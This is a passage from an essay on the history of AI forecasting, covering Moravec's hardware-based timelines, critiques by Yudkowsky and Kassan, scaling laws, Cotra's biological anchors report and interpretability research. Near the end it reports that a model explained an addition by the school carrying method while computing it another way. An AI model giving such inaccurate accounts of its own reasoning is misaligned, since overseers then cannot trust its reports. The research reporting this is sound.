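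The 1988 forecast was for about 2028, give or take a decade, and it expected a very expensive computer to be fast enough by 2010. The hardware arrived before both dates. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that ran at over ten trillion operations per second and cost about six million dollars. In 2017 Nvidia sold a graphics card with that speed for 699 dollars.

Some commenters questioned whether "human equivalence" meant an intelligent machine or only a fast one. Moravec did not distinguish sharply between the two. Lukas Finnveden found a sentence in the book where Moravec said a thousandfold error in his brain estimate would shift "the predicted arrival time of fully intelligent machines" by only 20 years. Moravec clearly thought he was predicting when intelligent machines would arrive. Yudkowsky's fictional Moravec claims much greater precision, with two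 errors in the same direction shifting his forecast by about seven years.

As of December 2026, Moravec's forecast for 2028 is still unresolved. He meant a robot that could see, move and reason as well as a person, and AI is much further along with the reasoning. It can prove theorems, but no robot can yet be trusted to cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen. Moravec had expected the opposite order. In 1991 he predicted general-purpose robots with the brainpower of a reptile for 2000 to 2010, robots that learn for 2010 to 2020, robots that simulate their surroundings for 2020 to 2030, and robots that reason after that.

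### Whether the brain can date AI at all

Yudkowsky's main objection survives his mistake about the date. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he argued that the arrival of AI depends on three things. One is the computing power available at time t, which we can call C(t). Another is how much people know by then about building minds, K(t). The last is the computing power needed to build one with a given amount of knowledge, R(K), which falls as knowledge grows. Human-level AI becomes possible when

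C(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

Moravec graphed the growth of available computing power and used a figure for the human brain as the amount AI would need. Yudkowsky objected that nobody could measure how well researchers understood intelligence, and that almost nothing was known about how much computing power AI would need, so even a perfect graph of available computing power could not give a date.

Yudkowsky supported this with an analogy to energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI should arrive once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because computers and brains use energy in quite different ways. They also use computation in quite different ways, so he argued that it is also a mistake to predict the date from when computers will match the brain's operations per second.

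He was also confident that a mind could run on much less computing than the brain uses. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a great many things at once, and anything it does in half a second or so can take at most about 100 sequential steps. A chip can perform billions of steps in sequence. A fast serial machine can always imitate a slow parallel one by doing its operations one at a time, but the reverse does not hold, so some tasks that take the brain a great deal of computation should take a chip very little. This fits Carlsmith's point about the bridge. It also means that R could lie anywhere below the brain's figure, and that people who do not yet know how to build a mind efficiently might need far more computing.

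Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, replied that hardware deserved its central place in forecasting. He argued that the computing power applied to AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so computing accounted for most of the change in AI's inputs. He admitted that the slowdown in price-performance had surprised Moravec and Kurzweil, and that AI was years behind Moravec's dates. But he added that an AI boom dependent on huge amounts of computing had come at about the levels of computing power Moravec had pointed to. Christiano replied that showing a forecasting method never works requires comparing it with another method, and he thought predictions based on the brain had done fairly well compared with the alternatives.

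Other replies claimed less for the method. The writer Gwern Branwen read Moravec as saying that the research could properly begin only once hardware was cheap. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, suggested that the brain's computing power might serve as an upper bound on what human-level AI requires. If researchers find good algorithms soon after the hardware for them appears, machines should match the brain by the time they have its computing power, or sooner if evolution's methods were wasteful. She doubted that researchers would find the algorithms so quickly, and pointed out that computers had already passed Moravec's estimate without human-level AI appearing.

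The analogy with watts refutes the bare argument that equal consumption means equal ability. It is less damaging to Moravec, who had some evidence that computing power and ability go together. His vision programs did more as they got more MIPS, and so did chess programs. Nobody had similar evidence for watts. But Moravec lacked a reason to think that the human level lay at 10¹⁴ operations per second rather than a hundred times higher or lower. Carlsmith's range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ spans about 13 doublings, which would take 20 years at one doubling every 18 months and 33 years at one every two and a half years. Larger budgets can shorten the wait, but then the date depends on how much investors spend as well as on how fast chips improve.

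Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue mainly to argue against Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which used comparisons with the brain to estimate the computing power needed to train an AI as well as to run one. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra gave even odds of "transformative AI" by 2052. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Alexander credits the report with predicting the current boom but says that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Moravec's much cruder calculation, more than thirty years earlier, produced a date that could still prove correct.

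## Whether better software follows from faster hardware

A computer as fast as a brain does nothing without a program. Forecasters who extrapolated from hardware therefore also had to assume, often without saying so, that researchers would find the necessary programs fairly soon once they had enough computing power.

### Moravec's evidence

Moravec gave an argument that better software follows from faster hardware. To explain why AI had achieved so little in half a century while computers improved so much, he said that AI researchers had not been using the improved computers. He estimated that general computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS in 1990. The first AI laboratories had the largest computers of the day. As funding fell and more groups shared it, researchers bought cheaper machines, which offset the gains in computing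 power. By 1990 a low-end personal computer costing 1,000 dollars ran at 1 MIPS, so researchers could not switch to anything cheaper. From then on the power available to an AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS in 1998, and programs that read print and recognised speech began to work.

Moravec also described how programs changed as machines got faster. In the late 1980s, at about 10 MIPS, programmers hand-coded detectors for the parts of printed letters. Above 100 MIPS, reading programs could learn an unusual typeface from examples, and the newest ones learned everything that way. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser from 1992, learned its words from hundreds of hours of recordings by volunteers. Moravec attributed the change to faster programs being able to weigh more hypotheses with more adjustable numbers, which beyond some point are too many for a programmer to set by hand.

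Chess was a useful comparison for Moravec because it escaped the freeze in computing power that affected other AI research. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Between 1956 and 1997, the best programs rose from a rating of about 800, a beginner's level, to over 2,700. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, careful tuning and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine. Another example came from mathematics, where in 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that had been open for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, and would have needed nearly five years at 1 MIPS.

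This is decent evidence, but it comes from problems where programmers already knew what to compute. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves, and a faster machine lets it look further. Even in chess, the relative importance of hardware and software depends on the level of play used for the comparison. Michael Hippke's measurements compare the program that won the 1995 world computer championship with a modern one. Modern software could have won that title with about a fiftieth of the computing, and modern hardware could have done it for less than a thousandth of the cost, so hardware looks more important. But software matters far more for reaching the playing strength of 2015, because the old program can hardly reach it on any machine.

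### Kassan's denial

Kassan rejected the idea that faster hardware leads to better software. Because there were no programs for human-level AI, he wrote, even with unlimited power and storage "we wouldn't know what to do with it". He cited a saying attributed to the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth, that software gets slower faster than hardware gets faster. Personal computers had improved a hundred thousandfold in 25 years, but word processors had not improved at the same rate.

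Wirth's law is a fair complaint about word processors. Their makers used the extra speed to add features and save programmers' time, since few customers would have paid for an efficient version. Software became much faster where speed mattered. Airlines and factories use commercial programs for mixed-integer optimisation to plan their schedules. On fixed hardware, the time these programs needed to solve a standard set of problems halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017, a total speed-up of roughly 700,000 times. About ten years of that progress came before Kassan wrote.

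Kassan's other argument was that the program would be too large for any team to finish. He estimated that the cortex has a thousand trillion synapses. If the program needed even one line of code for each, it would be 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows, and even at the lowest error rate ever observed in software, it would contain about 20 trillion errors. He considered the possibility that the program might be fairly simple, with all the complexity in the data for each synapse, but dismissed it because he thought the distinction between program and data was unimportant.

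That was his most consequential mistake. People have to write a program, but a computer can produce the data by training. OpenAI defined GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in fewer than 200 lines of code that used a general-purpose library, and training produced the model's 1.5 billion weights.

Kassan also objected that nobody could test a network on every input, since even an eight-by-eight grid of black or white squares has about 18 billion billion patterns, and that nobody could trace an error to its source and repair it. Developers still can't test every input, and they still release models that make things up. But they can judge a model from a sample of its work and train a faulty one further on examples of the right behaviour, which often works. Kassan also scorned the idea that intelligence would emerge from size alone. He argued that three million cockroach brains have as many neurons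 as a human cortex, but joining them together would produce nothing like a person. This is a good argument against merely adding hardware, though not against training a larger network on more data.

### The bitter lesson

Faster computers led to better software through machine learning. A computer a thousand times as fast runs hand-written rules a thousand times as fast, but the rules stay the same. If programmers instead write a procedure that learns, the faster computer can train a larger network on more examples, which produces a better program without anyone having to write it by hand.

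The computer scientist Richard Sutton made this a general rule in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to exploit more computation win in the end, "and by a large margin", and gave the falling price of computing as the main reason. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the subject. But in not much more time than a research project takes, far more computing becomes available, and a method that can use it overtakes the one with built-in knowledge. The lesson is bitter for people who have spent years building in that knowledge, as Lenat's staff did with Cyc.

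Sutton wrote after neural networks had already outperformed rival methods in vision, speech and Go. A rule based on the methods that succeeded may overlook general methods that also had plenty of computing power but failed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on this point. It compares two kinds of network that learn to predict text. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, dates from 1997 and reads one token at a time, carrying forward a summary of the earlier tokens. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and most language models now use, relates each token directly to the earlier ones.

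The experimenters trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of small sizes, from 1.6 million weights to between 20 and 30 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest standard of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extrapolating these results to the scale of training runs in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

Both designs are general methods with no built-in grammar, so Sutton's rule applies equally to each. Yet one gets much better results from extra computing than the other, and people had to invent it. The transformer may be exactly the kind of method Sutton had in mind, as his defenders can argue, but then people can use his rule to choose between the two designs only after someone has built both and tested them at scale.

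The comparison also bears on Kassan's claim that nobody would know what to do with unlimited computing. When he wrote this in 2006, the LSTM was nine years old. Researchers could have used the computing to train much larger LSTMs on text from the web, and the results would have kept improving, though each improvement would have required much more computing. Kassan was wrong, but hardly anyone could have proved it to him at the time.

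### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the errors of language models shrink as the models grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the result and wrote it in the form that people now usually quote:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.
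- N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict a text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69.
- A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the measurements: 406.4, 410.7, 0.34 and 0.28.

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00, which is approximate because the constants come from DeepMind's models and text. A model with ten times the weights and ten times the data would take 100 times the computing, and its loss would be 1.69 + 0.03 + 0.13 = 1.85. A loss of 2.00 represents the same uncertainty as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. At 1.85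 the number is 6.4, and at the minimum loss of 1.69 it is 5.4. A hundredfold increase in computing therefore removes about half of the avoidable error.

These returns are slow but predictable. A laboratory can train a few small models, fit a curve to their losses and estimate the loss of a very large model before paying to train it. Moravec had only a general impression that programs improved as machines did, whereas the scaling laws gave engineers a numerical estimate they could show to investors.

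The 2020 scaling curves predict loss, and no formula converts loss into the ability to prove a theorem or run a business. Nobody could have worked out from the curves which loss would correspond to human-level AI, or whether any would. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the curves are a non-causal model, like Moore's law.

The two papers also differed on how to use additional computing. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of it into a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, and demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights that outperformed one four times its size trained with about the same amount of computing. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the faults that later researchers found in the 2020 estimate: its models were too small, it left out the weights that convert tokens into numbers,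 and it used the same warm-up period for every training run. They calculate that correcting the balance between model size and data reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten at most of the scales developers now use.

Their own comparison of LSTMs and transformers suggests that a large enough change in a network's design makes the curve steeper. Several earlier studies had reported that design hardly affects the exponents, so that a better design lowers the whole curve without making it steeper.

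Since 2024, developers have also found gains that the formula leaves out, by training models through trial and error on problems with checkable answers and by letting them compute for longer before answering. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* counts this as one of only two real breaks in AI's trends so far, the other being a jump in the growth of training runs around 2010. It concluded in early 2026 that the scaling laws had mostly held.

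### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, *Biological Anchors*, made Moravec's kind of forecast much more carefully. Cotra tried to predict when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started with the amount of computing a brain does and estimated how much computing it would take to train a neural network of that size with the methods of 2020. She then adjusted the estimate for progress in algorithms and compared it with the computing that developers would be able to afford each year.

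She was unsure what to use as the target, so she weighted several guesses. One was based on all the computing that animals' nervous systems did over the course of evolution, almost all of it in nematode worms. Others depended on how far ahead an AI must plan, since a network that learns from the results of a year's work needs much more training than one that gets feedback within seconds. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

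The calculation rests on compound growth. Effective computing is the number of operations in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If it grows by a factor g each year and the target is R times the present level, the wait is

t = log R / log g.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the distance to be covered at about twelve orders of magnitude, so R is 10¹². With g at 3.6, the wait is about 22 years, and with g at 10.7 it is about 12. (Cotra's own date was later than this simple sum suggests, partly because she did not expect spending to keep up its early pace.)

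According to the article, she expected roughly 3.6, and the actual figure was 10.7. The second figure comes from Epoch AI data that John Crox used in 2025 to check a later version of the model by Tom Davidson. The expected growth in physical computing below is what the other expected figures imply.

| | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computing, growth per year | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
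| Efficiency of algorithms, growth per year | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective computing, growth per year | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Effective computing after six years | 2,200-fold | 1.5 million-fold |

The figures are rough, and 3.6 awkwardly appears as both the expected total and the measured growth in physical computing. Other published figures for Davidson's version are 2.5-fold expected and about 12-fold measured, which would make the error even larger.

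After six years, the two rates lead to results that differ by a factor of nearly 700. Algorithms account for a factor of about 150, and longer training runs and other small errors account for the remaining factor of four or five. Cotra forecast prices and spending well, even though few people in 2020 expected companies to spend so much on data centres.

Cotra based her estimate for algorithms mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computing it took to match AlexNet, the network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less, which meant that efficiency had grown by nearly 70 per cent a year, halving the computing needed about every 16 months. Cotra lowered the rate to about 30 per cent because she thought progress on a well-defined benchmark would overstate progress in general, since researchers could work directly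 on the benchmark but could not yet run experiments on a transformative model. The rate was later measured at 200 per cent a year, so her estimate would have been far too low even without the adjustment. She said she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any other.

By the same numbers, little of the growth in effective computing came from the trend that Moravec extrapolated. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two and a half years, price-performance grows about 1.3-fold a year. That is about an eighth of the total growth, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. Better algorithms supplied nearly half, and most of the rest came from companies spending more money and training their models for longer.

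### Whether the method was vindicated

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* defends Cotra's method as sound and attributes its wrong answer to a single bad number. Progress since 2020 did come largely from computing, and her way of measuring it still works. Crox recalculated Davidson's date with Epoch's numbers and got an earlier one, about 2030.

The defence is a little too generous. In that recalculation, the new growth rates alone moved the date only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from a judgement that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research. A date of 2030 matches what many people in the field now expect, but that expectation could be wrong. Cotra's median could also still prove correct, though she gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now favour.

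Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety at Apollo Research, had noticed the problem with the algorithm estimate two years after the report. He thought progress would be faster than Cotra assumed, and he criticised her for entering the most important rates as single values instead of ranges, which would have visibly raised the chance of an early date. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued mainly that the whole model depended on Moore's law continuing, but a brief remark that the algorithm forecast had very little support turned out to be the better criticism.

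David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in *Open Thread 422*, objected to Cotra's estimate of how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain. She settled on a factor of about 300, with a range from about 30 to 3,000, by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that these comparisons have almost nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, so someone using them in 2000 or 2040 would have got nearly the same answer. If so, the model's starting point was close to arbitrary, and correcting the growth rate would not fix that.

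Yudkowsky, who held that the brain's use of computing cannot be used to predict when AI will arrive, had also predicted that new methods would overtake the calculation. According to the retrospective, no new paradigm has appeared, and deep learning just succeeded sooner. Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant only revolutions, and that quite modest improvements within deep learning would be enough, such as models that compute for longer before answering. The two sides disagree partly about how large an improvement can be before it no longer makes sense to record it as a multiplier on computing. Yudkowsky did better on the date. He expected AI well before 2050, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or the many people looking for something better would find it.

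### How far better algorithms depend on scale

Cotra treated algorithms and computing as separate factors that can be multiplied. Gundlach and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. They started from an earlier estimate that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out where the gain came from. They removed recent improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing it needed. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers, predicted a total gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times because the improvements overlap.

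That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so they looked for gains that grow with the size of the training run. Suppose the avoidable loss falls as C⁻ᵖ with an old method and as C⁻ᵠ with a new one, where C is the training compute. The new method can then match the loss the old method reaches at C with less compute, by a factor proportional to C raised to the power 1 − p/q. This factor is the same at every scale if p and q are equal, and grows with C if q is greater than p.

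Extrapolation to the computing budgets of 2023 could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to transformers supplied a factor of 352, and a better balance between model and data another 3.7. Together they make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation runs from models with a few million weights to models many thousands of times larger, so the exact figures may not hold. The 22,000 figure may also have been too high, since another cited analysis would cut it about tenfold.

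If they are roughly right, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Compared with an LSTM, efficiency appears to have improved exponentially for years after 2017, even if nobody invented anything, because companies trained larger models each year. Compared with an early transformer, it improved much less.

This may also explain why the AlexNet study misled Cotra. Matching a network from 2012 takes less computing every year, so the study measured progress at small scales, where Gundlach and colleagues find it has been slow. If so, part of her mistake was to extend the trends in spending and algorithms separately and then multiply them, which counts some of the effect of spending twice. If companies stopped enlarging their training runs, a good part of what looks like algorithmic progress would stop as well.

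## The claim that a theory of intelligence must come first

Engineers trained the transformer alongside older designs and kept it because it predicted text better. They did not derive it from a theory of intelligence. In the 2000s, many sceptics and some strong believers in AI thought this kind of trial and error could not produce human-level AI.

People who said that a theory of intelligence must come first had different reasons, which readers often confused. Some thought that scientists must explain the human mind before engineers can build one. Others thought that builders must understand the design of whatever they build, whether or not it resembles a brain. Still others thought only that the field lacked some important idea. One of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, an aircraft designer has to know something about lift but doesn't need a theory of birds,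 and the missing idea may be an engineering trick that doesn't help explain minds.

### Explaining the mind

Kassan argued that the mind had to be explained first. Neuroscientists had no unifying theory, he wrote in 2006, so "we don't know what to build, much less how to build it." He borrowed the word "antiprogress" for a science in which people seem to know less as they gather more information. His evidence was that estimates of the number of neurons had risen in thirty years from between three and ten billion to 100 billion. Glial cells, which he took to outnumber neurons nine to one, had also turned out to do more than hold the brain together.

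This is weak evidence, because scientists who replace a bad count with a better one know more than they did. In 2009 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain and about as many other cells, so the nine-to-one ratio was wrong too. But Kassan was right that no theory tied the facts together, and neuroscientists still don't agree on one.

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and funded a large institute for brain research, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's date of 2045 in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks their argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and programmers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains or creating something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would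 take a massive acceleration of science. Allen and Greaves expected the other routes to be slow as well, because anyone copying a brain would still need to know how its parts work, and programs written from scratch were brittle. For example, a medical program full of facts about the body could not work out that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance.

They called the main obstacle the "complexity brake". In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes, they wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". A simple model shows how far this is from Kurzweil's view. Let K be the amount that scientists understand. If knowledge helps to produce more knowledge at a steady rate, then

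dK/dt = aK,

and K grows exponentially. If instead each new piece costs more effort in proportion to what people already know, then

dK/dt = b/K,

and K grows only as the square root of time. On the second equation, a science that took 50 years to reach its present understanding would need another 150 to double it. Real sciences also gain researchers and better instruments, so neither equation is a forecast.

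Kurzweil replied the same month that the brain's design cannot be more complicated than the instructions for growing it. He estimated that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, perhaps half of which concerns the brain. This limits how much is built in at birth, but it doesn't answer most of Allen's objection, because short instructions can be very hard to interpret. Biologists have had nearly the whole genome since 2003 and cannot work out from it how a brain thinks. Kurzweil's figure is more useful as a hint that much of an adult brain's complexity comes from growth and learning.

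Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, answered more directly that engineers can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. Nobody has yet done that with a human brain. Developers instead created language models more or less from scratch, without the science that Allen and Greaves thought necessary, and these models easily handle questions like the one about the tightrope walker. Allen and Greaves's premise about neuroscience has held up, but their inference was bad because they assumed that people could not create the software without knowing how cognition works. Their prediction that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045 is still open.

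### Kassan's impossible program

Kassan calculated that a brain program would be 25 million times as long as Windows, and he used this to argue that ignorance about the brain was fatal. Because large software projects fail more often than small ones, he put the chance of finishing this one at effectively zero. He assumed that somebody has to write and check every part, which turned out to be wrong because training now sets a network's weights.

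Kassan also calculated that the cortex was at least 600 billion times more complicated than any artificial neural network. He allowed ten thousand numbers for each real synapse and about 17 million connections for a network with three layers of 64 units. The 17 million figure is a mistake. It is 64 to the fourth power, but the layers he described have only about 12,000 connections. By his method, GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, is still some 57 million times simpler than the cortex, yet it writes fluent English. A machine can therefore use language with a small fraction of the complexity he attributed to the cortex.

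He wrote that studies of experts had shown that only beginners follow explicit rules. Experts respond to patterns and often do not notice that they are making decisions, so he argued that a program made of an expert's stated rules ought to be called a "beginner system". He took this as one more reason for pessimism, but it is also a reason to think that a machine could acquire a skill nobody can put into words, since people often acquire such skills by practising.

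### Understanding the design

Yudkowsky wanted the builders of an AI to know why their design would think, but he did not ask for a theory of the brain. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled talking to a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky answered that the man's ignorance was a fact about the man and could not be what made the networks work. He compared people who wanted to build AI without understanding it to alchemists, who memorised what they could do with acids but did not know that they lacked chemistry. He added that someone who knows only that birds fly will have trouble building a flying machine and needs the concept of aerodynamic lift.

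The history of flight supports him less than he thought. The Wright brothers had the concept of lift, but they got their numbers by testing about 200 small wings in a home-made wind tunnel in 1901. Over the next few years, mathematicians in Germany and Russia worked out why a wing produces the lift it does, but the Wrights did not use their work. The brothers carefully measured what they could not yet explain, much as AI developers later did with scaling laws.

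Yudkowsky listed five popular plans for getting AI without understanding it. One was to buy a computer as fast as the brain and run the best available neural networks on it. The others were to wait for the internet to become intelligent, type in enough common-sense facts, duplicate a brain part by part, and evolve a mind by simulated natural selection. He granted that duplication and evolution would work in the end, although evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He did not say the same of the neural network plan, which is the closest of the five to what AI companies later did.

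In *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, published on the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2008, he wrote that a neural network involves deeper mathematics than a program that reasons about Socrates being mortal. He also thought a network was easier to analyse, because more of the work happens inside the machine. But he objected that people had marketed networks as a revolt against logic and order, and in the comments he called himself "no fan of neurons". He preferred a robot he had seen whose builders knew exactly how it worked. It learned to run in about a minute, using some twenty artificial neurons, each with its own equation.

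Readers still argue over whether Yudkowsky was predicting that large opaque networks would fail or only warning that they would be dangerous. He did both, but only the warning is explicit. Readers have to infer the prediction from remarks such as his statement in December 2008 that intelligence is "mostly about architecture" and architecture "mostly about deep insights". Someone who believed this in 2008 would not have put money into training a very large network on web pages. By 2013 his institute had separated the two questions and made a better forecast. According to conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2013), it expected the fastest route to AGI to be a "massive kluge" and a safe system to need a different architecture.

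### Data in place of theory

Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, three researchers at Google, gave the best statement of the opposite view in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They argued that human language is too untidy for an elegant theory and that researchers should stop acting as if they were about to find one. Speech recognition and translation had advanced further than some tasks that look easier, such as sorting documents by subject. They attributed this to the huge quantities of transcripts and translations that people produce for their own purposes, which programs can learn from. They concluded that simple models with a great deal of data beat elaborate models with less.

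"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009) was right that the knowledge would come from large amounts of data, but less right about simple models. In its examples, these were often little more than tables of how frequently short sequences of words occur. Google had released such a table for sequences of up to five words, counted from a trillion words of web text. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five, so even a trillion words contain only a tiny fraction of them. To handle new sentences, a program must generalise from similar ones, and neural networks turned out to do this far better than tables of counts.

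Norvig also appears in Yudkowsky's account of a disagreement about Google's translator. None of the people who built its Arabic version spoke Arabic, and a man at a conference took this as a triumph for building things without understanding them. Yudkowsky disagreed, comparing the team to Deep Blue's programmers, who played chess poorly but understood how the machine chose its moves. He asked Norvig, who was there, and Norvig said the team had started with a proper calculation from the rules of probability and then moved a couple of steps away from it.

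The team in the anecdote understood how their program learned but did not know the language it had learned. Kassan thought builders needed both kinds of knowledge, while Halevy and colleagues thought it was enough to understand how a program learns.

Hanson also doubted that data would suffice, but because a mind needs a great deal of content, not because he wanted more theory. In a debate with Yudkowsky in December 2008, he called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. He argued that an AI would have to inherit big pieces of what humanity already knows, and hoped that projects like Cyc might supply some of it. Developers eventually got the content by training on text, which is hardly raw data, since the people who wrote it had already sorted the world into words and explanations. Hanson was right that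 an AI would need to inherit human knowledge, but he was wrong to expect that an architecture fed on data could not acquire it.

Shane Legg objected to putting theory first on practical grounds. In 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, he wrote that relying entirely on a single design that somebody could prove correct meant almost certain failure. He proposed funding several promising teams, dropping those that made no progress, and working on general ideas about safety in the background until one team made serious progress. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, a 2010 post on his blog The Multiverse According to Ben, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel similarly expected a useful theory of safe AI to come out of experiments with early systems. Legg's plan was a much better way to get capable AI than waiting for a proof, but its value for safety depends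 on people noticing in time that progress has become serious and being willing to change course.

### What researchers can explain about language models

Developers know every arithmetic operation that a language model performs and the details of its training procedure, but they mostly cannot explain why its billions of trained weights produce one answer rather than another. Interpretability research tries to explain this.

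The individual units of a neural network are hard to interpret because one unit may respond to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to describe the activity of the first as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a place or a rhyme. The researchers then trace how features influence one another on a particular prompt, and check the result by suppressing one feature or substituting another.

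In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a small commercial model produced some of its answers. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California's, the model answered Sacramento. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. It had evidently learned to add and to explain addition separately, so a model's own account is not a reliable guide to how it works.

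The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a companion paper, the more interpretable network that stood in for a model chose the same next token as the model about half the time. A person needed hours to work through a prompt of a few dozen words. Other laboratories had mixed results that year. Google DeepMind's team found that features of this sort did worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful requests, and by December complete reverse-engineering was no longer its main aim. OpenAI trained small models in which nearly all the weights were zero and could then follow whole mechanisms, such as the one for closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. But such models need a hundred to a thousand times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability.

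It takes far more work to explain how a model finds a long proof than how it names a capital. e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei Warns of the Danger of Black Box AI* (2025) reports that Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called that year for a kind of MRI scanner for AI because he thought AGI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. If Anyone Builds It's *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that people can understand intelligence in principle but are still far from doing so, and may have to replace many of the concepts they now use.

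The claim that builders must understand what they build has clearly failed as a claim about capability. People built machines that converse, write programs and prove theorems, and only afterwards began to find out how the machines do it.

### Whether there was already enough theory

A defender of this claim can reply that the builders did have a theory. They had calculus, statistics and information theory, and nobody could have trained a network without them.

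The early history of neural networks is the best evidence for this reply. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957 had inputs and one output, with nothing in between. With two inputs, it output 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ was greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. No weights and threshold can make it output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 when both inputs are 0 or both are 1. It must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must output 1 when only one input is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. Their sum is then also greater than t, so the perceptron outputs 1 instead of 0 when both inputs are 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published this and related results in 1969, and research on networks nearly stopped for a decade.

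A middle layer of units with curved responses solves the problem, but nobody knew how to train one. The solution, backpropagation, uses the chain rule of calculus to work backwards from the error L through each layer, and then changes every weight w by a small step:

w → w − η ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. Yudkowsky dated the method to 1974 and said that, without knowing the history, he would have guessed a few hours for the step from perceptrons to backpropagation instead of seventeen years. A small piece of theory really did hold the field up.

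The training target for language models came from information theory. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated how predictable English is by having people guess the next letter of a text. Developers train a language model by reducing its loss, which is Shannon's measure of surprise applied to the model's predictions. It was reasonable to expect that a program could not keep lowering its loss without picking up grammar and facts.

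But these theories did not predict that very large networks would work. The usual statistical explanation of why a program does well on new examples was that it is too limited to memorise its training examples. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image networks on pictures with random labels, which had no pattern to learn, and the networks memorised them perfectly. Networks of the same design did well on new pictures after training on the true labels. The usual explanation therefore could not be right for such networks, which had taken over image recognition four years earlier.

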